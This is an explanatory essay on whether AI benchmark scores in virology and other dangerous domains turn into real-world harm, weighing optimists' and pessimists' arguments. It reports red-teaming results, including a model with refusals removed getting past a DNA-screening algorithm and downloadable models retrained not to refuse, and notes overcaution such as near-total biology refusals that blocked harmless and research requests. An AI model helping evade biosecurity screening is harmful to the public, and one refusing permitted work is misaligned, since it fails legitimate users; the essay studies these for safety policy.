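# Does Measured AI Capability Become Real-World Harm?

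## What capability tests measure, and the steps between a score and a harm

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test new models for skills that could do serious damage if misused, such as breaking into computer networks, persuading voters or troubleshooting experiments with dangerous viruses. On many of these tests, the leading models now match or beat human experts. Optimists accept those scores but doubt that they lead to catastrophic harm, while pessimists see them as serious evidence that such harm is becoming more likely. They disagree mostly about the steps between a score and a harm, and different kinds of study provide evidence about different steps.

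The most common test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, such as virology questions with an answer key, on which researchers score models, often against human experts. A benchmark measures the model alone. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had, such as the internet. If 20 in 100 novices finish a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 30 in 100 finish it with a chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points. The most reliable way to measure uplift is a *randomised controlled trial* (RCT), in which researchers assign people to groups by chance, so that a difference in outcome comes from the treatment and not from, say, keener people choosing the chatbot. Some trials end in a *null result*, meaning that the researchers found no statistically significant effect, though there may still be one. In the Active Site trial, for example,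 153 novices did laboratory work with or without AI, and the AI group was not significantly more likely to finish the core tasks, according to an essay by one of the trial's organisers for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

*Marginal risk* is the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A chatbot that recites a page of a public textbook adds almost none. A *threat model* describes who would do the harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. In one such model, a person with no scientific training uses a chatbot to plan the reconstruction of a known virus. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that determining whether AI raises biological risk requires both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it.

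Estimates of marginal risk depend on what counts as "existing" in the definition. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of the threat model just given. Ten people without a science education had five hours to write a plan using Beam, the company's new model, and ten others used Kimi K3, a rival model that anyone can already download. Nobody worked with the internet alone. Seventeen of the twenty plans scored zero, and one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points, so the trial is nearly useless for ranking the two models. The low scores do suggest that neither model gave people like these much help in five hours. But comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a narrower test than comparing it with a search engine. If every developer uses the last downloadable model as the baseline, each release can appear to add little risk while the total help available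 keeps growing.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the benchmark that comes up most often in arguments about biological risk. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes a situation in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322, of which 221 contain an image. The team also excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

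For the human baseline, 36 virologists each answered only questions in their self-declared specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. They had internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The scoring rule is strict, so experts can average 22.1% and still be right about most individual statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's public report on the model's abilities and risks, explains that each question comes with four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it marks every true statement and no false one. If a virologist judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, the chance of getting the whole question right is $0.8^7$, or about 21%.

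OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the full test. When SecureBio compared it with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, o3 did better than 94% of them. This result made the benchmark famous, and the comparison was fair in one important respect, because the virologists were answering questions in their own areas of expertise. By the simplified arithmetic above, the increase from 22.1% to 43.8% corresponds to judging about 89% of individual statements correctly instead of about 81%, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than the doubled score suggests.

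The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio interprets the models' advantage as the wisdom of the crowd. In its view, models have absorbed the consensus of a whole field, while any one expert knows only part of it. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Once models outscore the people who write the answers, it is hard to tell whether the model or the key is wrong when they disagree.

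SecureBio states that the test does not measure hazardousness as such, since every technique in it is standard in beneficial research. One objection is that anyone able to ask such detailed questions must already know a good deal of virology. SecureBio partly concedes this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same chatbots can take a beginner far enough to get stuck on the kind of problem the test covers. That may be right, but it is a prediction about beginners, and no score on a question set can confirm it.

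Scores have kept rising. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that the top score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test. It beat every expert in the human baseline, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the next OpenAI flagship. In September OpenAI reported 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Because OpenAI trains its models to decline some of these questions, it also reported an adjusted score of 63.1%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 67.4%, from the company's own run.

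Downloadable models are not far behind, if they are behind at all. Reflection AI ran 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test, on which human experts average 21.1%. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, well above the experts' average. That score isn't directly comparable with the ones above because the questions are different and include no images.

Even the claim that a model troubleshoots at expert level depends on the format of the question. In another test of a similar skill, OpenAI asks its models to find the errors in published laboratory protocols and explain the fix in their own words. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on that test, below the 80th-percentile expert score of 54%.

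### Six links from a score to a harm

Suppose the score is right and the model really does have the skill. For a harm to follow, six things have to be true:

1. The model can do it.
2. A person can draw it out of the model.
3. That person can act on it.
4. Someone with the intent tries.
5. The attempt gets past defences.
6. The damage is large.

Peppin and colleagues describe a more specific version of this for biosecurity, the "biorisk chain." It starts with a malicious or misguided intention, moves through an idea, the genetic data of a pathogen, a live agent, and culturing and testing, and ends with release. The six links above are more general so that they also fit fraud or an attack on a network.

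Benchmarks measure what a model can do, which is the first link in the chain from capability to harm. Evaluators often turn off safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's content filters disabled.

Refusal tests, and "red-teaming" exercises in which testers try to trick a model into helping, cover part of the second link. SecureBio's BioTIER tests refusals with a set of prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards on, refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. Among the 13 downloadable models in Reflection AI's comparison, the best refused 77% of the high-risk prompts, two refused between 61% and 65%, and the other ten refused 36% or fewer. Refusals also give less protection in a downloadable model, because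 anyone who has the file can retrain the model to stop refusing. The second link also depends on the user, who has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong.

Uplift studies roughly observe the third link. A study in which participants write plans covers the planning part, and a trial in a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people physically handle biological or chemical materials, covers more. But the essay for METR points out that such a trial measures both the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. A null result could therefore mean that the model's advice was poor, that participants failed to elicit good advice, or that they got good advice but made mistakes carrying it out. While making the VCT, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model as good as they were would speed up their research, and almost all expected large gains. Yet all of them said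 they didn't use such models in their work, even though they had the training, the equipment and a legitimate reason to do so.

Researchers can't test the fourth link experimentally because they can't ethically recruit people who intend mass harm. They rely instead on prosecutions, incident reports, and developers' logs of attempted misuse. These records are plentiful for fraud, but so sparse for biological attacks that a decade with few or no attacks could reflect a lack of ability, a lack of interest, or luck.

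The fifth link can be tested against simulated defences and, where attacks are common, real ones. One defence against biological attack is that companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its trained refusals removed could get past one commercial screening algorithm on most attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient for a real attacker. The version with safeguards refused the task. SecureBio tested only one layer of defence, in software, and ordered no DNA.

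The sixth link shows up in loss figures after the fact, or, for disasters that have not happened, in history and simulation.

Since a catastrophe needs all six links, an attempt is no more likely to succeed than its weakest link. A benchmark score can rise from 22% to 67% while the total risk barely changes, if the benchmark doesn't measure the weakest link. The links are not independent, though. A model that gets better at troubleshooting strengthens the third link, and at the fourth, it may also draw in people who would otherwise not have tried. Some researchers assign a number to each link and multiply them, but the numbers for the later links rest on much less evidence. When Peppin and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2024, they knew of no empirical study connecting what people learn from a chatbot to any later stage of the biorisk chain, and they urged researchers to study the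 whole chain instead of the model alone.

### Capability thresholds

Developers cannot wait for evidence on all six links, so they have tied their decisions mostly to the first. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the point at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats.

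That threshold concerns the second and third links, but OpenAI uses tests of the first to estimate whether a model has reached it. The company's hypothesis is that the main obstacle for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by practice or from a teacher. It therefore runs four question sets on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. Its cutoff on the VCT is 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of the experts. GPT-6 Astra passed the cutoff on three of the four sets, so OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution, while noting that laboratory trials may yet change the conclusion. xAI reports a higher VCT score for Grok 4.6 but places the model below its own safety thresholds, because it thinks the results indicate limited practical help even for someone already trained. The scores come from separate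 runs and may not be strictly comparable, but they differ far less than the two companies' conclusions.

The dispute matters in practice because a test result can set off expensive action before anyone has seen a harm. Anthropic adopted its stricter ASL-3 protections because its models had improved to the point where it could no longer confidently rule out that they would help people with basic scientific training work towards such weapons. It did not claim to have shown that they would. Benchmarks used to be enough to settle the matter, since a model that did worse than experts was unlikely to be much of a danger, but the essay for METR observes that they can no longer clearly rule out danger. An RCT might, but it can take many weeks, and companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The safeguards themselves take months to build. OpenAI's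 *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* admits that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and says it will act early anyway. Acting early can also hinder legitimate researchers. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that when he set AI agents to check the facts in his review of this subject, he ran into refusals from nearly every model he tried and went back to checking it by hand.

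## The optimists' case: capability is not impact

When a developer adds safeguards because of a troubleshooting test, optimists think it is reacting to the wrong part of the chain from capability to harm. The fullest statement of their view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the idea to a conference of machine-learning researchers, putting AI "on the scale of the industrial revolution" and adding, "We're not AI skeptics." He and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that anyone can infer AI's social effects, good or bad, from its capabilities.

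Other optimists argue more narrowly that studies of AI and biological weapons are too weak to support the alarm. Kapoor has signed both this argument and the one that AI is a normal technology. A good enough experiment could overturn the argument about weak evidence, but the argument about normal technology is a claim about how societies absorb any invention.

### Invention, products and use

Narayanan and Kapoor split technical change into four stages: *invention* (developing new AI methods), *innovation* (building products with them), *adoption* (a person or firm deciding to use a product), and *diffusion* (the wider spread of use). In the programming example from Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people who make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a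 jump in AI methods can take decades to result in widespread use.

Electricity is the optimists' main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power made little visible difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

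Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators require them to be. Even outside such areas, many people can adopt AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

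Economists have a version of the argument that doesn't rely on historical analogy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on work by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who argue that automating most tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of research that AI can do and four years of clinical trials that it can't speed up. If AI cuts the six years to nothing, the drug still takes four, so development is only 2.5 times as fast. The trials are a *bottleneck*, a step that AI doesn't speed up and that therefore limits the whole process. In general, if the steps that AI can't speed up take a fraction $s$ of the original time, the total speed-up can't exceed $1/s$, however good the AI gets.

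Forecasting also provides some evidence. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but judge that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, which he conceded. This is only one forecaster, though, and if social effects are hard to predict, it is also hard to predict that they will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social effects are hard to predict. They point out that "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people expected had not materialised.

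They predicted that slow diffusion would "continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks." That prediction looks less likely to hold now than it did in April 2025. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, conclude that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is happening faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing. Electricity's 40-year timeline may still be the right guide to AI's effect on productivity, but it is a poor guide to safety if the operators of essential systems adopt AI before safeguards are in place.

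### Power and intelligence

Many arguments for catastrophe start from the idea that AI will become far more intelligent than people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that greater capability leads to loss of control only if the system first gains power and people then lose control of that power. They think those who worry about superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and rely on *alignment*, which tries to make a powerful system act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the system from gaining power.

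Most of the tools for this already exist in other fields of engineering. An organisation can give an AI system access only to what its task requires, audit it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a preset limit. It can also test the system on small decisions before trusting it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI "are (and should be) external to those systems," so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In October, Narayanan made the same case to a large audience in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

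The essay also makes the wrong comparison for assessing misuse. It denies that there is a useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI." That may reassure someone worried about AI acting alone, but a terrorist using a chatbot is also a person acting with the help of AI. The relevant comparison in that case is between attackers with AI and defenders with AI.

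### Defences downstream of the model

On misuse, the essay's central claim is that a model usually lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. An attacker who wants to get into a company through one of its employees might scan social media for personal details, pick a target, write a tailored email, and use the stolen password. Only the attacker's own code connects these steps, so the model that drafts the email receives just a request for persuasive writing, which could be for marketing or fraud. Training the model to refuse will therefore either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones.

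Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, at the points an attack must pass through. For phishing, these defences are email filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training, which companies have improved over decades against human attackers. For biological weapons, they are controls on buying materials and ordering DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models, but say this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk," because information about such weapons is already online. Restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

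The optimists oppose *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on downloadable models. They argue that it would be hard to enforce and would leave many applications dependent on a few models, so that one flaw would expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer *resilience*, a society's capacity to deal with harm, which includes preparing for it as well as recovering from it.

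The argument about context is convincing for phishing, where each step looks innocent, but less so for a request to troubleshoot work on a dangerous virus, which can look suspicious on its own. The comparison with the internet is also weaker now. It treats a chatbot as a source of information, but models now beat virologists even on questions that non-experts can't answer by searching the web. Downstream defences have vulnerabilities too, like the one SecureBio found in a commercial DNA-screening algorithm.

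### What changed by November 2026

In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Their statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), keeps the main thesis that human and organisational change limits the pace of AI's impact more than progress in capabilities does. It charts people by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. The statement rates many AI executives high on the first and low on the second. It gives the same rating to some of the industry's strongest critics, saying they concentrate on slowing capabilities because they too assume that no downstream bottleneck will limit AI's impact.

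The new organisation wants to score high on both, which changes the role of bottlenecks. In 2025 they were mostly reasons to expect gradual change, although the essay also recommended that governments help useful AI spread. Now they are "only the *starting point* of analysis." If clinical trials will hold up AI-designed drugs, the next question is how to make drug testing faster without making it unsafe. Institutions provide stability but also need "serious reforms." The 2025 essay already recommended resilience as the approach to catastrophic risk. Kapoor and colleagues now call it the most neglected part of the defence and say it "must become central."

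The clearest change is on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. The 2025 essay accepted that this was possible but said the speed of progress in methods was "not directly relevant to the question of impacts." In 2026, measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement is the first item on the research agenda. The team's first test asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The group plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which is necessary because the 2026 result could be out of date within months.

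### The demand for better evidence

The narrower complaint is about the quality of the evidence and doesn't depend on a theory of how technology spreads. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research on AI and biological risk and found it "nascent, often speculative in nature," or limited in its methods and transparency. Several authors worked at Cohere and Mistral, which sell language models, and others worked at universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

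Peppin and colleagues examined four exercises in which people used chatbots to plan an attack. In the first, small groups of students used chatbots, but there was no comparison group, so the exercise could not show whether a search engine would have served them as well. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, added a group that had only the internet, and neither found statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but published neither the sample size nor enough detail to judge significance. Peppin and colleagues wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase, but Anthropic had not published enough for them to know this about its study. They also noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in most of this work.

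The review was just as sceptical about specialised AI tools that might help someone design a new toxin. Protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, the best-known system for this task, were worse targets for drug-design software than structures found by experiment. The review concluded that the available science did not support the popular concerns.

The review is now weak evidence about today's models because the chatbots it covered were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. Even for those chatbots, studies of 45 or 100 people that found no effect could have missed a moderate one. The review's standards for evidence have held up better, and Reflection AI's trial of Beam would not have met them because it had no internet-only group. But people who agree on every study can still disagree about what to do while evidence is missing. Peppin and colleagues thought that unproven risks did not justify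 the attention they were getting, whereas Anthropic later added safeguards because it could not rule the risk out.

Officials have reached similar conclusions for other reasons. Peppin and colleagues report that the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology decided in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk "at this time," because they offered no new information beyond the internet. This claim is only about marginal risk, and it would no longer hold once a model did something the internet can't. The White House was less guarded in September 2026, when it called the alarm about AI overblown, according to *Rival AI labs converge on a slowdown, Washington balks* (Linford, 2026).

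Lee Vinsel, who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, looks instead at ordinary users. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he observes that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable." That is relevant to forecasts of sudden social upheaval but has little bearing on mass-casualty attacks, which very unusual users would carry out.

### Does slow diffusion apply to attackers?

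The essay's evidence for slow diffusion comes from lawful users such as hospitals, factories and car companies. A hospital needs regulatory approval, has to consider lawsuits and must retrain its staff, while a criminal has no regulator to satisfy and is already breaking the law. Criminals can also tolerate error rates that would ruin a legitimate product. No hospital wants a tool that misses two thirds of sepsis cases, but a fraudster can profit from emails that fail 99 times in 100 if they cost almost nothing to send.

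AI transforms an economy only when millions of people change how they work, but one successful attacker may be enough for a catastrophe. If each of $n$ independent attempts has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a success rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 63% for a thousand attempts and only 0.5% for five. So this objection to the optimists' case is very strong for crimes that many people attempt. For biological attacks, which few people attempt, its strength depends mainly on whether AI raises $p$, draws in more people, or both. The bottleneck arithmetic doesn't help the optimists much here, because it concerns speed, and a plot that takes three years can still succeed.

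Narayanan and Kapoor also said that they were describing "the median outcome." Someone could accept that description and still worry about catastrophe, which almost everyone would consider a rare outcome.

Optimists can reply that attackers have bottlenecks too. In the phishing example, the attacker has to build something that connects the steps, which is innovation in the essay's sense. Unreliability, the main obstacle to useful AI agents in business, also hurts attackers, since an agent that makes mistakes can set off an alarm. Biological work also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

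This reply is right about the present obstacles, but it doesn't show that they will last. According to the essay itself, more general AI methods reduce the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task, and criminals can benefit from this too. Once one criminal has built a working tool, others can copy or buy it. The 30,000 figure is also a baseline, and the question about uplift is whether AI will raise it.

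The optimists' other reply is that defenders adopt AI too. Google, for instance, has added language models to its *fuzzing* tools, which feed software many odd inputs to expose flaws, so that its engineers can fix the flaws before attackers find them. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has also committed $25 billion to societal resilience. The foundation's programmes include the prevention of engineered pandemics and the safety of critical systems, according to its *Resilience in the age of AI*.

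But many of the defenders are the same hospitals, utilities and firms that, according to the diffusion argument, are slow to adopt AI. If they need ten years to reorganise around AI and attackers need one, defenders could be at a disadvantage for nine years even with better technology. Optimists can partly answer this, because some defences don't require every organisation to change. A few companies can update the browsers, email filters and operating systems that most people use, and a few suppliers can screen most DNA orders. Where protection depends on thousands of separate institutions, slow diffusion is a reason for pessimism. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend incentives for defenders to adopt AI, which suggests they don't expect adoption to be fast enough otherwise.

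### What would change the optimists' minds

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even "in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement in AI capabilities," though they allowed that parts of it might need revising eventually. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, with recursive self-improvement as his example. This is the closest he has come to naming a development that would end the framework's usefulness, though he was "not particularly losing sleep over it" and denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

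The 2025 essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The second prediction is hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which participants lose nothing by changing their minds, and even one in which participants gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. They also call the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric, because very fast adoption in consequential tasks could happen before regulators can intervene.

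For network attacks, they argue that restricting AI would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes," but they don't say how large a change would count or how to measure it. They attach no such condition to their claim about biological weapons, so it is unclear what result short of an actual attack would lead them to withdraw it.

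## The pessimists' case: tests are meant to warn before the harm

Pessimists want capability tests to give warning before an attack, while people can still prepare. That means acting on a test result before anyone can prove harm. Most of them accept that a test score is not itself a harm. Some go further, such as Brent and McKelvey (2025), whose paper for the research organisation RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded from a set of examples that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. The more common position requires only that models might be capable of this.

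The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the research for policymakers, describes an "evidence dilemma." Capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Pessimists think waiting is a much worse mistake than acting too early when the risk is biological weapons.

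### Safeguards take time

Anthropic's safeguards give an idea of the delays. Its teams were already building its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in October 2024, according to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026). It first applied them to a model seven months later, in May 2025.

Getting the safeguards to work well took longer. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because a skilled attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million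 contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Evidence also takes a long time to gather. The Active Site laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running, according to the essay for METR. If a developer released a model, waited a year for a trial to show that it was dangerous, and only then spent seven months building safeguards, the model would be in use without them for 19 months. Later trials should be faster, but even a six-month trial would leave the model without safeguards for 13 months.

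This is a better argument for building safeguards early than for switching them on early. The METR essay treats these as separate decisions, and a developer could in principle keep finished filters in reserve until a trial went badly. But its author suspects that early use is worthwhile, because stress-testing and customer complaints help developers fix mistakes. The history of Fable 5 fits that view.

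Waiting is also riskier for models that people can download. The developer can't tighten the safeguards on copies people already have, as it could if it ran the model on its own computers, so its last chance to act on a warning is before release.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a successful biological attack would kill a million people, a yearly chance of 0.15% gives an expected loss of 1,500 deaths a year, and a chance of 1.0% gives 10,000. Forecasters have given figures of roughly this size. In either case, most years would have no deaths from such an attack. This is why pessimists aren't reassured when someone calls catastrophe unlikely or says the median outcome is fine.

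Multiplying probability by death toll is easy to abuse, since a large enough imagined death toll can make any risk look important. Justifying a safeguard also requires knowing how much of the probability comes from AI and how much of that part the safeguard would remove. Still, if the higher figure might be right, finding out whether it is matters a great deal, and the obvious way to do so is to wait and see whether anything happens.

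Waiting turns out to be nearly useless. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, and then three years pass without an attack. The probability of three quiet years is $0.9985^3$, or 99.55%, on the lower hypothesis, and $0.99^3$, or 97.03%, on the higher. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the higher hypothesis is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9703}{0.5 \times 0.9703 + 0.5 \times 0.9955} \approx 49.4\%.$$

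So three years without an attack should lower this person's estimate only from 50% to 49.4%. It would take about 257 years without one to lower it to 10%. A single attack within the three years would raise it to about 87%.

The same reasoning gives a very different result for fraud. Suppose one hypothesis is that criminals using cloned voices will defraud 15 of a bank's customers a year, and the other is that they will defraud 100, so the ratio between the predicted rates is the same as before. If the frauds happen independently, the chance of a month without any is about 29% on the lower hypothesis and 0.02% on the higher. One such month would therefore reduce belief in the higher hypothesis from 50% to less than 0.1%. The result depends on how many more events one hypothesis predicts than the other over the period. That difference is about seven in a month for the fraud and about 0.03 in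 three years for the biological attack.

The example assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. If models are getting more useful to attackers, quiet years with old models are even weaker evidence about next year. But the calculation barely changes anyone's view, so pessimists have to argue for the higher figure, 1.0%, on other grounds.

Attempted attacks are more common than successful ones, so they are one place to look for evidence. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the seven kinds of activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development." That wording also covers a lot of legitimate research, so it doesn't establish that anyone wanted a weapon, but the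 report makes it harder to argue that nobody with relevant training is asking AI models for this kind of help.

### Old models and unpractised users

Optimists have better evidence than the lack of reported harm. In some experiments, AI gave people no statistically significant help. Pessimists reply that these studies tested models that are now out of date, on people who had barely learned to use them. In the Active Site trial, which used models from mid-2025, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment may be the easiest way to ask what went wrong. The METR essay adds that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial that starts as soon as the model is released will miss them.

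People with some training may also benefit long before novices do. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours testing a version of the company's web-browsing agent that would not refuse requests. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still lack practical skill and judgement, and the agent made errors that could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The experts worried most about resourceful, persistent novices, who may be rare in a trial of recruited volunteers.

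In a newer exercise, Anthropic gave teams of practised users 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest public model, to work on demanding scientific scenarios, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of the 16 participants in that scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, meaning the graders did not think the work would succeed.

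The METR essay takes a more cautious view than many pessimists do. It says nobody yet knows whether trials underestimate or overestimate the real effect, and that the Active Site result showed the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. Critics can also object to any null result by saying the study used old models, because developers release new ones every few months. That objection matters only if the newer models are better at the thing that held participants back.

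### "We cannot rule it out"

Low benchmark scores used to be reassuring, but that reassurance disappeared as scores rose. This had already happened by July 2025 with one of OpenAI's virology tests, on which even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored above the human average of 40%.

Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches a capability threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The threshold here was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below this threshold. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better in Anthropic's tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. *Activating AI Safety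 Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had still not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, but released it with them anyway.

The main protection is a set of *classifiers*, separate language models that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. They target long, repeated assistance rather than single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop criminals from stealing the model.

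OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had been close to the threshold, and that a series of seemingly minor improvements can carry a model across it. No single test result required the decision. The agent did no better than earlier models on the virology test and remained below the experts on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who said that releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible." OpenAI used almost the same wording about evidence when it classified GPT-5.

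Others also thought the two companies' approach was reasonable. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the international report, describes it as the approach major developers took in 2025. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised OpenAI's decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

### What the companies state now

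By late 2026 Anthropic had gone beyond "cannot rule out" for known weapons. In June it wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having what it now calls CB-1 capability, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges that the newer model *has* this capability. This is a judgement from tests, not a report of harm.

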